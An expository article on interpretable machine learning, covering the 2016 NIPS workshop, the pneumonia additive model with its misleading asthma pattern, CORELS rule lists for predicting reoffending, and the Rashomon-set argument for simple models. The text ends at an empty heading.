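# Research on interpretable machine learning for complex systems: what it has and has not achieved

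## What interpretability research set out to do

Interpretable machine learning is research that tries to make learned models, and the patterns they find in data, understandable to people. A learned model is a function that turns inputs into a prediction, using numbers that a computer has fitted to past examples. Large models combine so many of these numbers in such complicated ways that nobody can tell from them why the model made a particular prediction. Researchers who had taken quite different approaches to this problem met in Barcelona on 9 December 2016 for a one-day workshop, "Interpretable Machine Learning for Complex Systems", which was part of NIPS (Neural Information Processing Systems, now NeurIPS), one of the main machine learning conferences.

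Andrew Gordon Wilson, Been Kim and William Herlands organised the NIPS workshop *Interpretable Machine Learning for Complex Systems*. They begin their abstract by saying that deep neural networks (layered models that learn their own features from the data) have succeeded at recognising objects and speech, but that people find those features hard to interpret. The organisers asked for methods that predict accurately and also "learn structure which provides new fundamental insights into the data". They gave the example of a complex model built to forecast crime. Officials might study the structure the model has learned to find out what drives crime, and write better policy. If the model forecasts well because it has learned how the geometry of past clusters of crime affects later crime, its builders can use that fact to design a better forecaster.

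The organisers invited work on deep learning, rule-based models, visual analytics and causality. They also invited work on kernel methods (which predict from the similarity between cases), tensor methods (which handle tables with more than two dimensions), generalised additive models (which add up separate curves, typically one per input) and symbolic regression (a search for a formula that fits the data). These topics share little mathematics, and the talks in the workshop programme, NIPS (2016), were just as mixed. Rich Caruana described a model of deaths from pneumonia. Maya Gupta spoke about making a model's predictions match common sense, so that a predicted house price never falls when the house gets bigger and nothing else changes. Jonathan Pillow looked for sparse structure in brain scans. Scott Lundberg and Su-In Lee won a best-paper award for the work behind SHAP, a method that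 divides a prediction among its inputs. The posters, which Nuit Blanche's *#NIPS2016* (2016) lists with their abstracts, covered topics ranging from websites at risk of hacking to treatment rules for asthma.

### Understanding the world and understanding the model

The crime example mixes two aims, learning about the world (what drives crime) and learning about the model (why its forecasts come out well). Freiesleben, Molnar and colleagues (2022), in *Scientific Inference with Interpretable Machine Learning*, call these aims scientific inference and model audit, and insist that they "must not be conflated". An auditor starts out suspicious of the model and checks it against standards or answers she already has. A scientist has to start with some trust in the model, because she hopes it has found something she does not know. An auditor may also want to see what the model does with impossible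 combinations of inputs, which are of no use to a scientist because nothing in the world corresponds to them. Scientists still need audits, and Freiesleben and colleagues would have them audit and repair a model several times before drawing any conclusion from it.

*The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (Lipton, 2016) considers crime forecasts that help decide where police officers go. Such a forecast can be accurate and still carry the racial bias of its training data, and it can reinforce that bias by sending more officers to neighbourhoods that are already over-policed. A correct reading of the model would then describe the crime records, which partly reflect police activity.

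The gap between model and world does not depend on bad records, however. Haufe, Wilming and colleagues (2024), in *Explainable AI needs formalization*, give an example with just two inputs. Let Y be the quantity to predict, and let X2 be a nuisance that has nothing to do with Y. The other input mixes the two:

X1 = Y − X2

The model receives two inputs, X2 and X1 = Y − X2, but not Y itself. It can predict Y perfectly by adding them, because (Y − X2) + X2 = Y. If Y is 7 and X2 is 3, then X1 is 4, and the model adds the 3 back. Both inputs have a weight of 1. It is correct to report that the model weighs X2 as heavily as X1, but wrong to conclude that X2 by itself carries information about Y, since X2 and Y are independent by construction.

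Statisticians call X2 a suppressor variable because it improves the prediction by cancelling noise in another input. Haufe and colleagues give a medical example. Suppose a disease depends on blood pressure but not on age. Normal blood pressure changes with age, so a good model uses age to correct the reading and gives it a weight, even though age has no bearing on who falls ill. The obvious check, deleting X2, does not catch the mistake because the predictions get worse, which makes X2 look important.

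This happens even in a sum of two inputs, about the simplest model there is, so being able to read a model does not protect the reader from misinterpreting it. Haufe and colleagues conclude that nobody can interpret any model unambiguously without knowing the causal structure of its training data. *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (2021), an earlier study from the same line of work, calls an input important only if it has a real statistical link to the target. That seems right for questions about the world, but it goes too far as a general rule, because someone who asks only what this model does with X2 can get a full answer from its weight of 1.

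*True to the Model or True to the Data?* (Chen, Janizek and colleagues, 2020) takes roughly this position. An applicant refused a loan needs an explanation that is true to the bank's model, because the model made the decision. A biologist who wants to know which genes affect how a leukaemia responds to drugs needs an explanation that is true to the data. The particular model is incidental to the biologist, because another might have fitted the data equally well using different genes.

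### The basic terms

Researchers try to make models understandable to people in two broad ways. One is to restrict a model's form before training so that a person can follow how it reaches its predictions. This produces an interpretable model, such as a list of three if-then rules that a clerk can apply by hand. The other is to train whatever model predicts best and then use a separate method to produce an account of its behaviour, called a post hoc explanation. An example is a heat map that marks the parts of an X-ray that a network's output responds to most.

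Freiesleben and colleagues illustrate the appeal of both simple and complex models with the school grades of Portuguese pupils. A linear model that predicts the mathematics grade from the Portuguese grade has two parameters, and both are easy to interpret. The predicted mathematics grade is 10.46 for a pupil with an average grade in Portuguese, and each extra point in Portuguese adds 0.77 to the prediction. A neural network that uses all the recorded attributes cuts the mean squared error from 16.0 to 8.9, though part of that gain must come from the extra inputs. None of the network's weights can be interpreted in this way, so anyone who wants to learn from it has to analyse it from outside.

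*Interpretable machine learning* (Murdoch, Singh and colleagues, 2019) describes the drawbacks of each approach. A restricted model may predict less well when the underlying relationship is complicated. A post hoc method doesn't change the predictions but may misdescribe the model, adding a second source of error. Faithfulness is how well an explanation matches what the model does. In an example from Lipton, one model chooses moves in a game, and a second model, trained on the remarks of human players, gives reasons for them. Nothing guarantees that these reasons are faithful, because they can sound plausible even if they had nothing to do with the move.

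Structure learning means inferring a model's form from data, as well as its numerical values. In one of the workshop papers in Nuit Blanche's list, a program works out which components, such as a trend or a repeating cycle, make up a series of air travel figures. A probabilistic model defines a probability distribution over data, which makes it possible to calculate how uncertain its estimates are. The straight-line model of the pupils' grades is probabilistic because it includes a random error term. Its estimated slope is 0.77, with a 95% interval of 0.63 to 0.91. The reliability of that interval depends on whether the relationship is a straight line with errors of the kind the model assumes.

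AUC, a common score for predictions, is the chance that a model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one. Random guessing scores 0.5 and perfect ranking scores 1. Chen and colleagues trained a model that uses age, income, blood pressure and waist size to predict who will die within five years. Its AUC was 0.772, so given a random person who died and a random person who survived, the model assigns the higher risk to the one who died about 77% of the time. AUC measures only ranking, and Lipton points out that it offers little assurance that decisions based on the model are acceptable.

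### Who asks, and what for

Many machine learning systems need no explanation, either because their mistakes have minor consequences or because long use has shown that they work. Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017) give the example of sorting post by postcode in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, which covers the subject of Doshi-Velez's talk at the workshop. They argue that people want explanations when the problem statement is incomplete, because nobody has managed to express everything that matters as a quantity to optimise. They distinguish this incompleteness from uncertainty that engineers can calculate, such as the uncertainty in an estimate of a missile's position. If a clinical system aims to lower cholesterol but ignores whether patients will stick to the treatment, its goal is incomplete, and error bars will not show the omission.

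People want explanations of models for different reasons. For *Explainable Machine Learning in Deployment*, Bhatt, Xiang and colleagues (2019) interviewed about fifty people from roughly thirty organisations. Data scientists wanted help with debugging; one wondered whether 5 inputs might do as well as 60. Financial firms had to put every model through an internal audit by risk and legal teams. Loan officers and content moderators received explanations alongside the predictions they had to act on. One company needed reasons it could give customers for underwriting decisions. However, most explanations went to the engineers who had built the models, and few reached the people affected by the decisions.

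Scientific insight hardly came up in those interviews, but it did in a newer survey. *Position* (2026) reports a survey of 34 researchers and practitioners about a recent project. Of these, 58.8% wanted to understand patterns in data, the same share wanted to increase trust, 52.9% wanted to debug a model, and 8.8% (three people) mentioned compliance with regulations. The sample is small and consists of people who already work with these methods, so the survey doesn't show what patients or loan applicants want.

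A refused applicant may want to know what to change next time, or may want to contest the decision. According to Lipton, contesting it requires an explanation whose claims could be shown to be false, and a way to change the decision if they are. In 2016 Lipton found little published work that addressed this.

Job titles are a poor guide to any of these needs. Suresh, Gomez and colleagues (2021), in *Beyond Expertise and Roles*, note that a doctor and a patient both count as "consumers" of a diagnostic model, although the doctor has to reconcile the output with clinical experience and the patient has to decide whether to accept a treatment. The paper therefore describes people by what they know and, separately, by what they are trying to do. Haufe and colleagues add that one explanation cannot serve everyone. If a hiring model puts weight on an applicant's sex, an engineer who wants to drop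 unused inputs needs to know only that the weight is not zero. A regulator needs to know why the weight is there, because the model may be using sex to predict performance or, as with X2 above, to remove the influence of sex from another input.

### How to test an explanation

Doshi-Velez and Kim sort tests of interpretability into three levels by who takes part and what task they do. In an application-grounded test, experts do the real task. For example, doctors diagnose patients with the help of explanations, and researchers check whether they catch more errors. Explanations written by other humans are an important point of comparison in these tests. In a human-grounded test, lay people do a simpler task that keeps the essence of the real one. They might see an input and an explanation and have to predict the model's output, or say what would have to change for the output to be different.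 A functionally grounded test has no human participants. Researchers choose a measurable proxy for interpretability, such as the number of inputs a model uses, and show that their method scores well on it.

Tests without people cost less, but they depend on earlier experiments with people. A small model counts as more interpretable than a large one only if experiments have shown that people cope better with small models. Even then, size is a shaky measure. *XALIGN* (2026) reports that Lage and colleagues found cognitive complexity to be a better predictor of user performance than model size alone. Doshi-Velez and Kim accept all three levels of evaluation, provided the claim matches the test. For example, a claim that a method helps doctors needs a test with doctors, or at least an experiment on a closely related task.

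Human judgement is a fallible check on explanations. An expert may reject a correct explanation because the pattern behind it is new to medicine, or may gain a false sense of understanding from a wrong one. Haufe and colleagues therefore also want tests on artificial data, where researchers know the right answer because they put it there.

All of this presumes some agreement about what the tests measure, but Lipton had argued six months before the workshop that there was none, because "interpretability" names several different things. It can mean that a person can take in a whole model at once and work through every calculation in a reasonable time. It can mean that each input and weight has a plain meaning, or that training provably reaches a single solution. Or it can mean only that the model comes with a useful post hoc explanation. Training a linear model with thousands of inputs provably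 reaches a single solution, but nobody can take in the whole model at once. A compact neural network may be easier to step through than a deep decision tree. The meaning of a weight can also change with the model's other inputs. In a model of flu risk, the weight on flu vaccination can be positive or negative, depending on whether the model also includes old age, infancy and weak immunity.

Lipton argued that every claim of interpretability should fix a definition, and that anyone who offers a post hoc explanation should state its purpose and show that the explanation serves it. Otherwise researchers may tune explanations to please people and produce ones that are plausible but misleading. Doshi-Velez made much the same complaint in her talk, saying that asking for "interpretability" is as vague as asking for "good predictions". Doshi-Velez and Kim were more hopeful that experiments would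 clarify the concept. They imagined a large table of real tasks and methods, with each cell recording how well a method performed on a task, from which researchers could work out which factors matter. They admitted that filling it would be expensive.

Researchers still do not agree on how to use the terms "interpretable" and "explainable". *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021), a survey of the field, says that papers with "explainability" in the title are sometimes about interpretable models and vice versa, so that even specialists struggle to follow the literature. According to *GFGE* (2026), some writers hold that interpretable models explain themselves, others hold that explainable models are interpretable but not the reverse, and others use the two words interchangeably.

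We can look past differences in terminology by asking four questions about each piece of work: what somebody needed to know or decide, whether the method explained the model or the system behind the data, how the researchers tested the explanation and on whom, and whether anyone used the result. *Interpretability Can Be Actionable* (Orgad, Barez and colleagues, 2026) bases its argument on use. It counts work as actionable when the findings lead people to make decisions outside interpretability research that they would not otherwise have made, and it describes growing concern that much of the field has had no such effect. At a 2025 workshop on this theme, 21.8% of submitted papers had at least one reviewer who marked them as not actionable enough.

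## Predicting deaths from pneumonia with an additive model

The model of pneumonia deaths that Rich Caruana described at the Barcelona workshop grew out of a 1990s project in which researchers at the University of Pittsburgh and Carnegie Mellon University wanted to know which people with pneumonia could safely stay at home. According to figures cited in *Predicting dire outcomes of patients with community acquired pneumonia* (Cooper, Abraham and colleagues, 2005), hospital care costs on average 18 to 28 times as much as care at home. A reliable estimate of each patient's risk of dying would let doctors admit those at high risk and send the rest home with antibiotics.

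The project's first data set held the records of 14,199 adults whom 78 American hospitals had treated for pneumonia in 1987 and 1988. It listed 46 facts about each patient, such as age, asthma, blood pressure and chest X-ray findings, and whether the patient died in hospital. Cooper, Aliferis and colleagues (1997), in *An evaluation of machine-learning methods for predicting pneumonia mortality*, trained eight kinds of model on 9,847 of these patients and tested them on the other 4,352. When they used each model to pick out the roughly 30% of patients it predicted were most likely to survive, fewer than 1.5% of those picked had died, whichever model they used. The models' error rates were all within one percentage point of each other. The researchers would have needed between 27,000 and 2.6 million patients, depending on the comparison, to show that any of the other models really differed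 from logistic regression.

Neural networks had a clear lead over logistic regression only on the project's second data set, which covered 2,287 patients, including some who stayed at home. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) reports an AUC of 0.86 for a neural network on that data set and 0.77 for logistic regression. On the first data set, the neural network's AUC was about 0.02 higher.

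### The asthma rule

The project also tried a rule learner, a program that searches the records for if-then rules. Ambrosino, Buchanan and colleagues (1995), in *The Use of Misclassification Costs To Learn Rule-based Decision Support Models*, give the example of a rule that labels patients high risk if their systolic blood pressure is below 60. A second program then chose a subset of the rules. It applied a heavier penalty for labelling a patient who died as low risk than for labelling a survivor as high risk. The project's doctors wanted a death rate of about 1% among patients labelled low risk. One set of rules achieved this, labelling 1,521 of the 4,352 test patients low risk, of whom 15 died. A single rule was easy to read, but the sets in the 1997 comparison contained between 90 and 427 rules.

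The rule learner produced a rule that a history of asthma lowers a patient's chance of dying from pneumonia. Caruana (2017), in *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, recalls asking the project's doctors about it. They considered asthma a serious risk factor but said the pattern was probably real. They explained that people with asthma watch their breathing and seek help sooner, and that hospitals probably admitted most of them at once, some straight to intensive care. In the doctors' view, this care worked so well that patients with asthma died less often than other pneumonia patients. Caruana and colleagues state this explanation as fact, while the 2017 account presents it as the doctors' judgement. Neither describes a check against treatment records.

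If the doctors were right, the rule was accurate for asthmatic patients who received fast, intensive care. However, the project's goal was a model to help decide who would receive hospital care. If the model rated asthmatic patients as low risk, hospitals might send them home without the treatment that had made their risk low.

The team knew its data had this kind of weakness. All the patients in the first data set were in hospital, so Cooper and colleagues had to assume in 1997 that anyone very unlikely to die in hospital would also be very unlikely to die at home. That assumption fails for patients with asthma. A trial that assigned patients to home or hospital at random would have made the assumption unnecessary, but the researchers ruled this out as unethical because some severely ill people would have been sent home.

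Predicting a different outcome might have helped. For the second data set, Cooper and colleagues predicted "dire outcomes", which included death, severe complications and admission to intensive care for respiratory failure. This measure counts an asthmatic patient's respiratory failure in intensive care as a bad outcome even if the patient survived, but it still does not count admission as a precaution.

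The neural network had learned from the same records, so the team was sure it had picked up the asthma pattern too. They could have tried to repair it, for example by deleting the asthma input or retraining it without asthmatic patients. According to Caruana and colleagues, they decided against this because they could not tell what else needed repair. Pregnant women, for instance, might also have received aggressive treatment, and the network might have rated them as low risk for that reason. The team therefore chose logistic regression for use with patients. It had also learned the asthma pattern, but the researchers could see the negative weight on asthma and change it.

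### How the additive model works

Logistic regression gives each input a single weight, so ten more years of age have the same effect at 30 as at 70. To get around this, the project's medical experts had cut age and other measurements into ranges by hand. A generalised additive model learns a curve for each input instead. Caruana and colleagues used a version that also includes some pairs of inputs:

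log(p / (1 − p)) = β0 + Σ fj(xj) + Σ fij(xi, xj)

Here p is the probability of death, p / (1 − p) is the odds, and the left-hand side is the log-odds. On the right, β0 is a constant that sets the average risk, each fj is a curve for one input, and each fij is a surface for a pair of inputs, which can be drawn as a heat map. Nothing else enters the prediction, so a person who looks at all the graphs has seen the whole model. The model includes pairs because the effect of one input can depend on another. In the pneumonia data, risk rises with age among patients without cancer, but among those with cancer it is highest for the youngest. Adding an age curve to a cancer score cannot reproduce this pattern.

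Researchers now call this kind of model an explainable boosting machine, because a computer fits it by boosting, which means correcting the model's errors step by step. Every curve starts flat at zero. The program compares the current predictions with what happened to the patients, and fits a very small decision tree to the errors using one input, such as age. The tree might only split the patients at age 67 and assign a number to each side. The program adds a small fraction of those numbers to the age curve, recalculates the errors and moves on to the next input. It cycles through the inputs until further rounds no longer improve predictions for patients held back from the fitting. Because each tree uses only one input, all the age trees add up to a single age curve.

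The program also repeats the training on random samples of the patients and averages the results, a method called bagging. This averaging makes the curves less dependent on a few unusual patients. Caruana and colleagues used 100 repetitions for pneumonia and drew error bars to show how much the curves varied between them.

Caruana's *Friends Don't Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models* (2022) describes how the program adds pairs of inputs to the model. It first fits the single-input curves, freezes them and calculates the errors that remain. It then ranks the possible pairs by how well they match those errors, and uses boosting to fit only the best ones. The 46 pneumonia inputs form 1,035 pairs, of which the final model uses 10, so it has 56 graphs in all.

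### Accuracy and discoveries

Caruana and colleagues trained and tested the new model on the same 14,199 patients as the 1997 comparison, 10.86% of whom had died. They also tried a much larger task, predicting which patients would be back in hospital within 30 days of going home. The table gives the AUC of each method.

| Method | Pneumonia deaths | Readmission within 30 days |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.843 | 0.752 |
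| Additive model, single inputs only | 0.854 | 0.780 |
| Additive model with pairs | 0.858 | 0.783 |
| Random forest (an average of many large trees) | 0.846 | 0.767 |
| LogitBoost (another boosting method) | 0.849 | 0.784 |

The differences for pneumonia are small, but a later test supports the additive model's lead over logistic regression. In *How Interpretable and Trustworthy are GAMs?*, Chang, Tan and colleagues (2021) randomly split the same data five times and got average AUCs of 0.853 for a boosted additive model and 0.837 for logistic regression, each with a standard deviation of 0.006. Their table doesn't include a neural network, though Caruana describes the additive model as equal to the best networks of the 1990s.

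The additive model learned the asthma pattern again. It also lowered the predicted risk for patients with chronic lung disease or a history of chest pain, patterns that nobody had noticed in the original project. Caruana and colleagues suspect that the cause is again earlier and more aggressive care. They could also read the age curve in detail. It is flat at −0.27 up to about 50, crosses zero at about 70 and reaches +0.35 at 86, with small jumps at 67 and 86. They suggest that retirement and the accompanying change of health insurance might explain the first jump. They wonder whether the second arises because doctors treat patients over 85 differently, or whether it is spurious.

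The heart-rate curve exposed a fault in the data and its effect on the model. Chen, Tan and colleagues (2023) found in *Missing Values and Imputation in Healthcare Data* that the model added 0.22 to the log-odds for any heart rate between 38 and 125, a range that covers nearly every healthy adult. The records contained no heart rates in that range. The heart rate was entered as zero for 91% of patients, and the model had interpolated between the dangerous rates on either side of the gap. Chen, Tan and colleagues write that earlier users of the data had missed this problem, although a table note in the 1997 comparison mentions that the database stored both normal and missing values as zero.

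The readmission task is a harder test of readability. The training data covered 195,901 patients and 3,956 inputs, and the resulting model has 4,456 terms, too many to study one by one. Caruana and colleagues instead list the terms that add most to one patient's risk. Their first example is a patient with a predicted readmission risk of 93% who had been an inpatient 19 times in the past year. The top terms are mostly counts of hospital stays, followed by large doses of an antibiotic and of a heart drug. The list is easy to follow but leaves out most of the calculation. The six terms shown add up to about 1.5 points of log-odds, while a risk of 93% is about 5 points above the average risk of 8.91%. Hundreds of smaller terms may make up the difference.

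### Editing the model

This example shows how an edit changes the prediction for a hypothetical 86-year-old with asthma whose other terms add up to zero. The base rate of 10.86% gives log-odds of log(0.1086 / 0.8914) = −2.11. A total of s converts back into a probability as 1 / (1 + e^(−s)). The age score comes from the real model, but the asthma scores are invented for illustration. The model's learned score for asthma is −0.2, and an expert redraws it as +0.2.

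| Terms included | Log-odds | Predicted risk of death |
|---|---|---|
| Base rate | −2.11 | 11% |
| Base rate and age (+0.35) | −1.76 | 15% |
| With asthma as learned (−0.2) | −1.96 | 12% |
| With asthma as edited (+0.2) | −1.56 | 17% |

The edit takes seconds and needs no retraining. It multiplies the predicted odds of death by about 1.5 for every asthmatic patient and does not change the predictions for other patients.

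Choosing the new number is difficult. Deleting the asthma term gives 15% for this patient, and reversing its sign gives 17%. Nobody can tell from the hospital records which is better, because they contain no asthmatic patients whom doctors left at home. The heart-rate fault was easier to fix because Chen, Tan and colleagues knew that patients with a recorded rate of zero mostly had normal heart rates. They could therefore redraw the normal range at about the level that the model had learned for zero. For asthma, the number has to come from medical knowledge about what causes what, which researchers sometimes draw as a diagram with arrows from causes to effects.

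Measuring accuracy on a test set does not reveal the problem either. Asthmatic patients in the test set received the same fast care as those in the training set, so a model that rates them as low risk scores well. A correction that makes the model safer for deciding admissions will probably lower its AUC. Caruana points out that the unedited model, though dangerous for deciding admissions, would suit an insurance company that wants to know how many patients will die under existing care.

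Caruana advises against removing asthma from the data before training. He recommends keeping every suspect input in the model until its effect is visible, then editing it. If asthma is missing, correlated inputs can take over its effect, where people are unlikely to notice it. The same argument also counts against the edit. One of the 46 inputs is the number of other diseases a patient has, and the 1997 comparison includes asthma in that count. Chronic lung disease and wheezing are also inputs. Those inputs' curves may include some of the protective effect of asthma care, which redrawing the asthma graph does not remove.

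### How far to trust the curves

Overlapping inputs cause a more general problem. Suppose two inputs always have the same value. A model that gives the first a score of 0.4 and the second a score of 0 will make the same predictions as one that gives each a score of 0.2. Both versions fit the data equally well, so the fitting program determines which one is produced. Caruana and colleagues warn that adding or removing inputs and retraining would change some of the other curves for this reason, and that the curves should not be read as causal effects.

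Chang and colleagues, who include Caruana, measured how much a model depends on the program that fits it. In one comparison they changed only the order in which boosting handles the inputs. The standard program takes them in turn, while the altered one always works on whichever input reduces the error most. The two resulting models were almost equally accurate on records of criminal defendants. The standard model showed a clear effect of race, but the altered one showed almost none, because boosting had used stronger inputs that overlap with race instead. Someone checking for racial bias would have formed opposite impressions from the two models.

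Researchers also compared boosted trees with splines, the smooth curves that statisticians have traditionally used in additive models. In intensive-care data, someone had filled in missing measurements of blood oxygenation with the average value, 332. Most patients without a measurement were relatively healthy, so the boosted trees showed a sharp drop in risk at exactly 332. The splines could not bend that sharply and gave a distorted curve from 300 to 600. Trees are better at finding this sort of fault in the data.

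But trees can also produce jumps that are absent from the true relationship. In the same data, the boosted curve for systolic blood pressure dips near 175, 200 and 225. Chang and colleagues suggest that doctors treat patients more aggressively above those thresholds, much as they did with asthma. But when they replace the real outcomes with artificial ones generated from a smooth curve, the boosted trees still show a drop at 175 and a jump at 225. The treatment explanation could still be right, but the dips are weak evidence for it. The same doubt applies to the jumps at 67 and 86 in the pneumonia model.

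In 2015 Caruana and colleagues argued that the fine detail in their curves was probably genuine, because a spline model without it was less accurate, performing closer to logistic regression. Chang and colleagues later undermined this argument by using a different spline program, which got an AUC of 0.852 on the pneumonia data, practically the same as the 0.853 for boosted trees. Accuracy therefore gives little reason to prefer the jagged age curve to a smooth one. Chang and colleagues still recommend trees overall, because trees did better across six criteria, which included recovering known curves from artificial data.

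Error bars should help a reader decide which details to believe, but the usual ones are too narrow. Fang, Tan and colleagues (2026) tested them on artificial data in *Statistical Inference for Explainable Boosting Machines*. They retrained the model on 250 random resamples and used the spread of the results to build 95% intervals. These intervals contained the true value only 29% to 51% of the time, depending on the number of inputs.

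To fix this, they change the boosting step to keep a running average of the trees instead of the standard sum. With enough rounds, the result converges to a weighted combination of the training outcomes, and the size of the weights determines how uncertain each curve is. The new intervals contained the true value about 95% of the time. They were also much wider than the old ones, nearly seven times as wide in the test with five inputs, which suggests that the old intervals were far too narrow. The new method's predictions were less accurate than the standard model's in these tests.

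The new intervals do not yet apply to the pneumonia model. Fang and colleagues worked with outcomes measured on a continuous scale, such as body weight, and leave yes-or-no outcomes such as death to future work. Their theory also assumes that the true curves have no sudden jumps, so it would not provide a neutral test of whether the jump at 67 is real. An interval describes only what would happen with another sample of similar patients. For asthma, another sample from the same hospitals would most likely show the same misleading benefit.

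### Use with patients

A simple model from this line of research did reach hospitals. *A prediction rule to identify low-risk patients with community-acquired pneumonia* (1997) presents the Pneumonia Severity Index, which uses 20 facts about each patient to sort patients into five classes by their risk of dying within 30 days. The researchers derived it from 14,199 inpatients, apparently the same ones, and tested it on 38,039 others and on the 2,287 patients in the second data set. According to *Hospital Admission Patterns in Adult Patients with Community-Acquired Pneumonia* (2020), the index is the preferred tool in American guidelines for judging whether an adult with pneumonia needs to be in hospital, and patients in the two lowest classes should normally stay at home. Studies of several thousand patients in five countries have found that using the index benefits patient care.

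Caruana and colleagues tested the additive model on stored records, and they describe the screens that doctors would see as part of a future deployment. Cooper and colleagues had proposed a suitable trial in 1997, in which randomly chosen doctors would have access to a model when deciding where to treat a patient. The model would prove useful if those doctors sent more patients home than the other doctors did and their patients did at least as well. Neither the 2015 paper nor Caruana's 2017 account reports such a trial of the additive model.

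## Predicting reoffending with rules short enough to read

Showing the whole pneumonia model takes 56 graphs, but some prediction problems allow a model that fits in four lines. The best-known example is predicting whether a defendant will commit another crime. American courts estimate this risk with COMPAS (Correctional Offender Management Profiling for Alternative Sanctions), a commercial tool that turns the answers to more than 130 questions into a score from 1 to 10. Its maker, Northpointe (now Equivant), keeps the formula secret. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica analysed the scores of defendants in Broward County, Florida, and argued that the scores were biased against black people, but nobody outside the company could check where such a bias came from.

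Angelino, Larus-Stone and colleagues (2017), in *Learning Certifiably Optimal Rule Lists for Categorical Data*, asked whether a model that anyone can read would do as well. Their program, CORELS, searches for the best short list of if-then rules. They ran it on 6,907 of the Florida records to predict who would face a new criminal charge within two years of the COMPAS assessment, as 46% of the defendants did. It found this list:

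1. If the person is male and aged 18 to 20, predict yes.
2. Otherwise, if the person is 21 or 22 and has 2 or 3 prior offences, predict yes.
3. Otherwise, if the person has more than 3 prior offences, predict yes.
4. Otherwise, predict no.

The first rule that fits a person determines the prediction. The rules predict that a man of 19 with no record will reoffend and that a woman of 30 with three prior offences will not.

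Angelino and colleagues divided the records into ten parts and tested on each part a list learned from the other nine. On average, the lists were right 66.5% of the time, compared with 66.0% for COMPAS, counting a score of 5 or more as a prediction of reoffending. Results varied by about two percentage points from one part to the next, so this difference is too small to be meaningful. Seven of the ten runs produced the list above or an equivalent one, and the other three added a rule for ages 23 to 25. Eight other learning methods, including random forests, did no better.

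None of these models is very accurate. Predicting that nobody will reoffend would be right 54% of the time. Angelino and colleagues also warn against basing policy on their lists, which give equal weight to false alarms and missed reoffenders. But their result undermines the case for a secret formula, since 130 questions gave no measurable advantage over age, sex and prior offences.

### How the search proves that a list is the best

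The rule learner in the pneumonia project could not tell its users whether a better set of rules existed. CORELS can. It first builds a stock of possible conditions, such as "male and aged 18 to 20", by taking yes-or-no facts one or two at a time. The Florida data gave about 122 conditions. A rule list is an ordered selection from this stock, and CORELS looks for the list d with the lowest value of

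R(d) = error(d) + λK

Here error(d) is the share of training cases that the list gets wrong, K is the number of rules before the final "otherwise", and λ is a penalty for each rule. Angelino and colleagues set λ to 0.005 for the Florida data, so an extra rule is worth adding only if it corrects at least 0.5% of the training cases, or about 31 people.

Checking every list would take far too long, because there are about 25 billion ways to choose and order just five conditions. CORELS avoids checking most of them by examining how lists begin. Once a rule has decided a case, no later rule can change the prediction, so the mistakes and penalties from the opening rules set a lower bound on R for every list that begins with them.

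Suppose the best list so far has three rules and an error of 33.5%, so that R = 0.335 + 0.015 = 0.350. The program then tries a pair of opening rules that by themselves misclassify 34.5% of all cases. The lower bound on R for any list that starts with this pair is 0.345 + 0.010 = 0.355, which is worse than 0.350. The program can discard the pair, together with the 1.7 million five-rule lists that start with it.

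Other bounds remove more candidates. Every rule in an optimal list must correctly classify at least a share λ of the cases. If two openings contain the same conditions in a different order, they cover the same people, so CORELS keeps only the better order. Without this step, Angelino and colleagues could not solve most problems of a reasonable size. CORELS also counts unavoidable errors, which occur when people with identical recorded facts have different outcomes.

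When no openings are left to examine, the best list found is the best possible. CORELS usually finds this list within seconds and completes the proof in about ten minutes. The proof applies to the training data, the chosen conditions and the chosen λ. It does not guarantee accuracy on new people, and different age bands might allow a better list.

### Optimal trees

A rule list is a decision tree that branches on one side only. A full tree can keep splitting on both sides, which gives it more freedom but makes the best tree harder to find. CART, a standard program from 1984, builds trees greedily, choosing the split that looks best at each step and never going back to improve an earlier one. It can therefore miss two facts that are informative only in combination.

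Newer programs minimise the error of the whole tree plus a penalty for each leaf, the end point of a branch. Once a split divides the cases, the best subtree for one side does not depend on the other, so a program can solve each side separately and reuse the answers. Arslan, van der Linden and colleagues (2025), in *SORTeD Rashomon Sets of Sparse Decision Trees*, say that optimal trees on average balance size and accuracy better than greedy ones.

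These programs bear on an old dispute over whether accurate prediction requires complex models. Leo Breiman, one of CART's inventors, wrote in 2001 that it generally does, and gave trees an A+ for interpretability but only a B for prediction. Rudin, who also co-wrote the CORELS paper, replies in *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma* (2025) that the B applies to CART and not to decision trees in general. Rudin argues that a good small tree may exist even if CART cannot find it. The Florida data only weakly supports this point, since CART was about as accurate there as CORELS.

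### Why a simple model might lose nothing

Breiman also observed that very different models often fit the same data about equally well. He called this the Rashomon effect, after a film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of the same event. Hsu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *The Double-Edged Nature of the Rashomon Set for Trustworthy Machine Learning*, define the Rashomon set as

R(ε) = { f in F : obj(f) ≤ obj(f*) + ε }

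F is a class of models, such as all trees up to a given depth. The function obj(f) is a model's error plus any penalty for size, f* is the best model in the class, and ε is a small margin, typically equivalent to one to three percentage points of accuracy. If the best tree scores 0.350 and ε is 0.010, every tree that scores 0.360 or less is in the set. According to Arslan and colleagues, even with just ten inputs and four levels of splits, the set can contain more than a trillion trees.

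Rudin argues that a large Rashomon set removes the conflict between accuracy and simplicity. She starts from noise, which here means that people with identical records can have different outcomes. Noise makes a model's measured error vary more from sample to sample, so models that fit their training data closely do worse on new cases. Analysts respond by switching to a simpler class of models, in which a larger share are about equally good.

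For the rest of the argument, we can think of each model as a point, with similar functions close together. A large enough set of good models contains whole neighbourhoods of points. Simple functions can often approximate complicated ones, so a neighbourhood around a wiggly curve will usually include a smoother curve. Since the smoother curve is also in the set of good models, it is nearly as accurate as the best model.

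This reasoning holds only if there is enough noise to make the set large and the simple class is flexible enough to approximate the complex one. Straight-line models often fail the second condition. For example, the risk of reoffending falls with age and then levels off, which a straight line cannot reproduce. Rudin's definition of simplicity is probably broader than Breiman's was. She counts any model that fits on an index card or a sheet of paper, including additive models and optimised trees.

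The argument does not apply to images and text because their labels contain little noise. For example, a picture of a chair always shows a chair. With so little noise, there may be far fewer near-best models, and there is no particular reason to expect a simple one among them. Rudin accepts that huge neural networks dominate these tasks.

Rudin came to this view partly through work that started in 2007 on predicting manhole fires and explosions in New York from repair tickets and electrical records going back to the 1880s. Boosting and other complex methods did no better than logistic regression, whose models power engineers could read. The engineers' comments helped the team correct the data and refine the problem.

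### Testing the claim on tables

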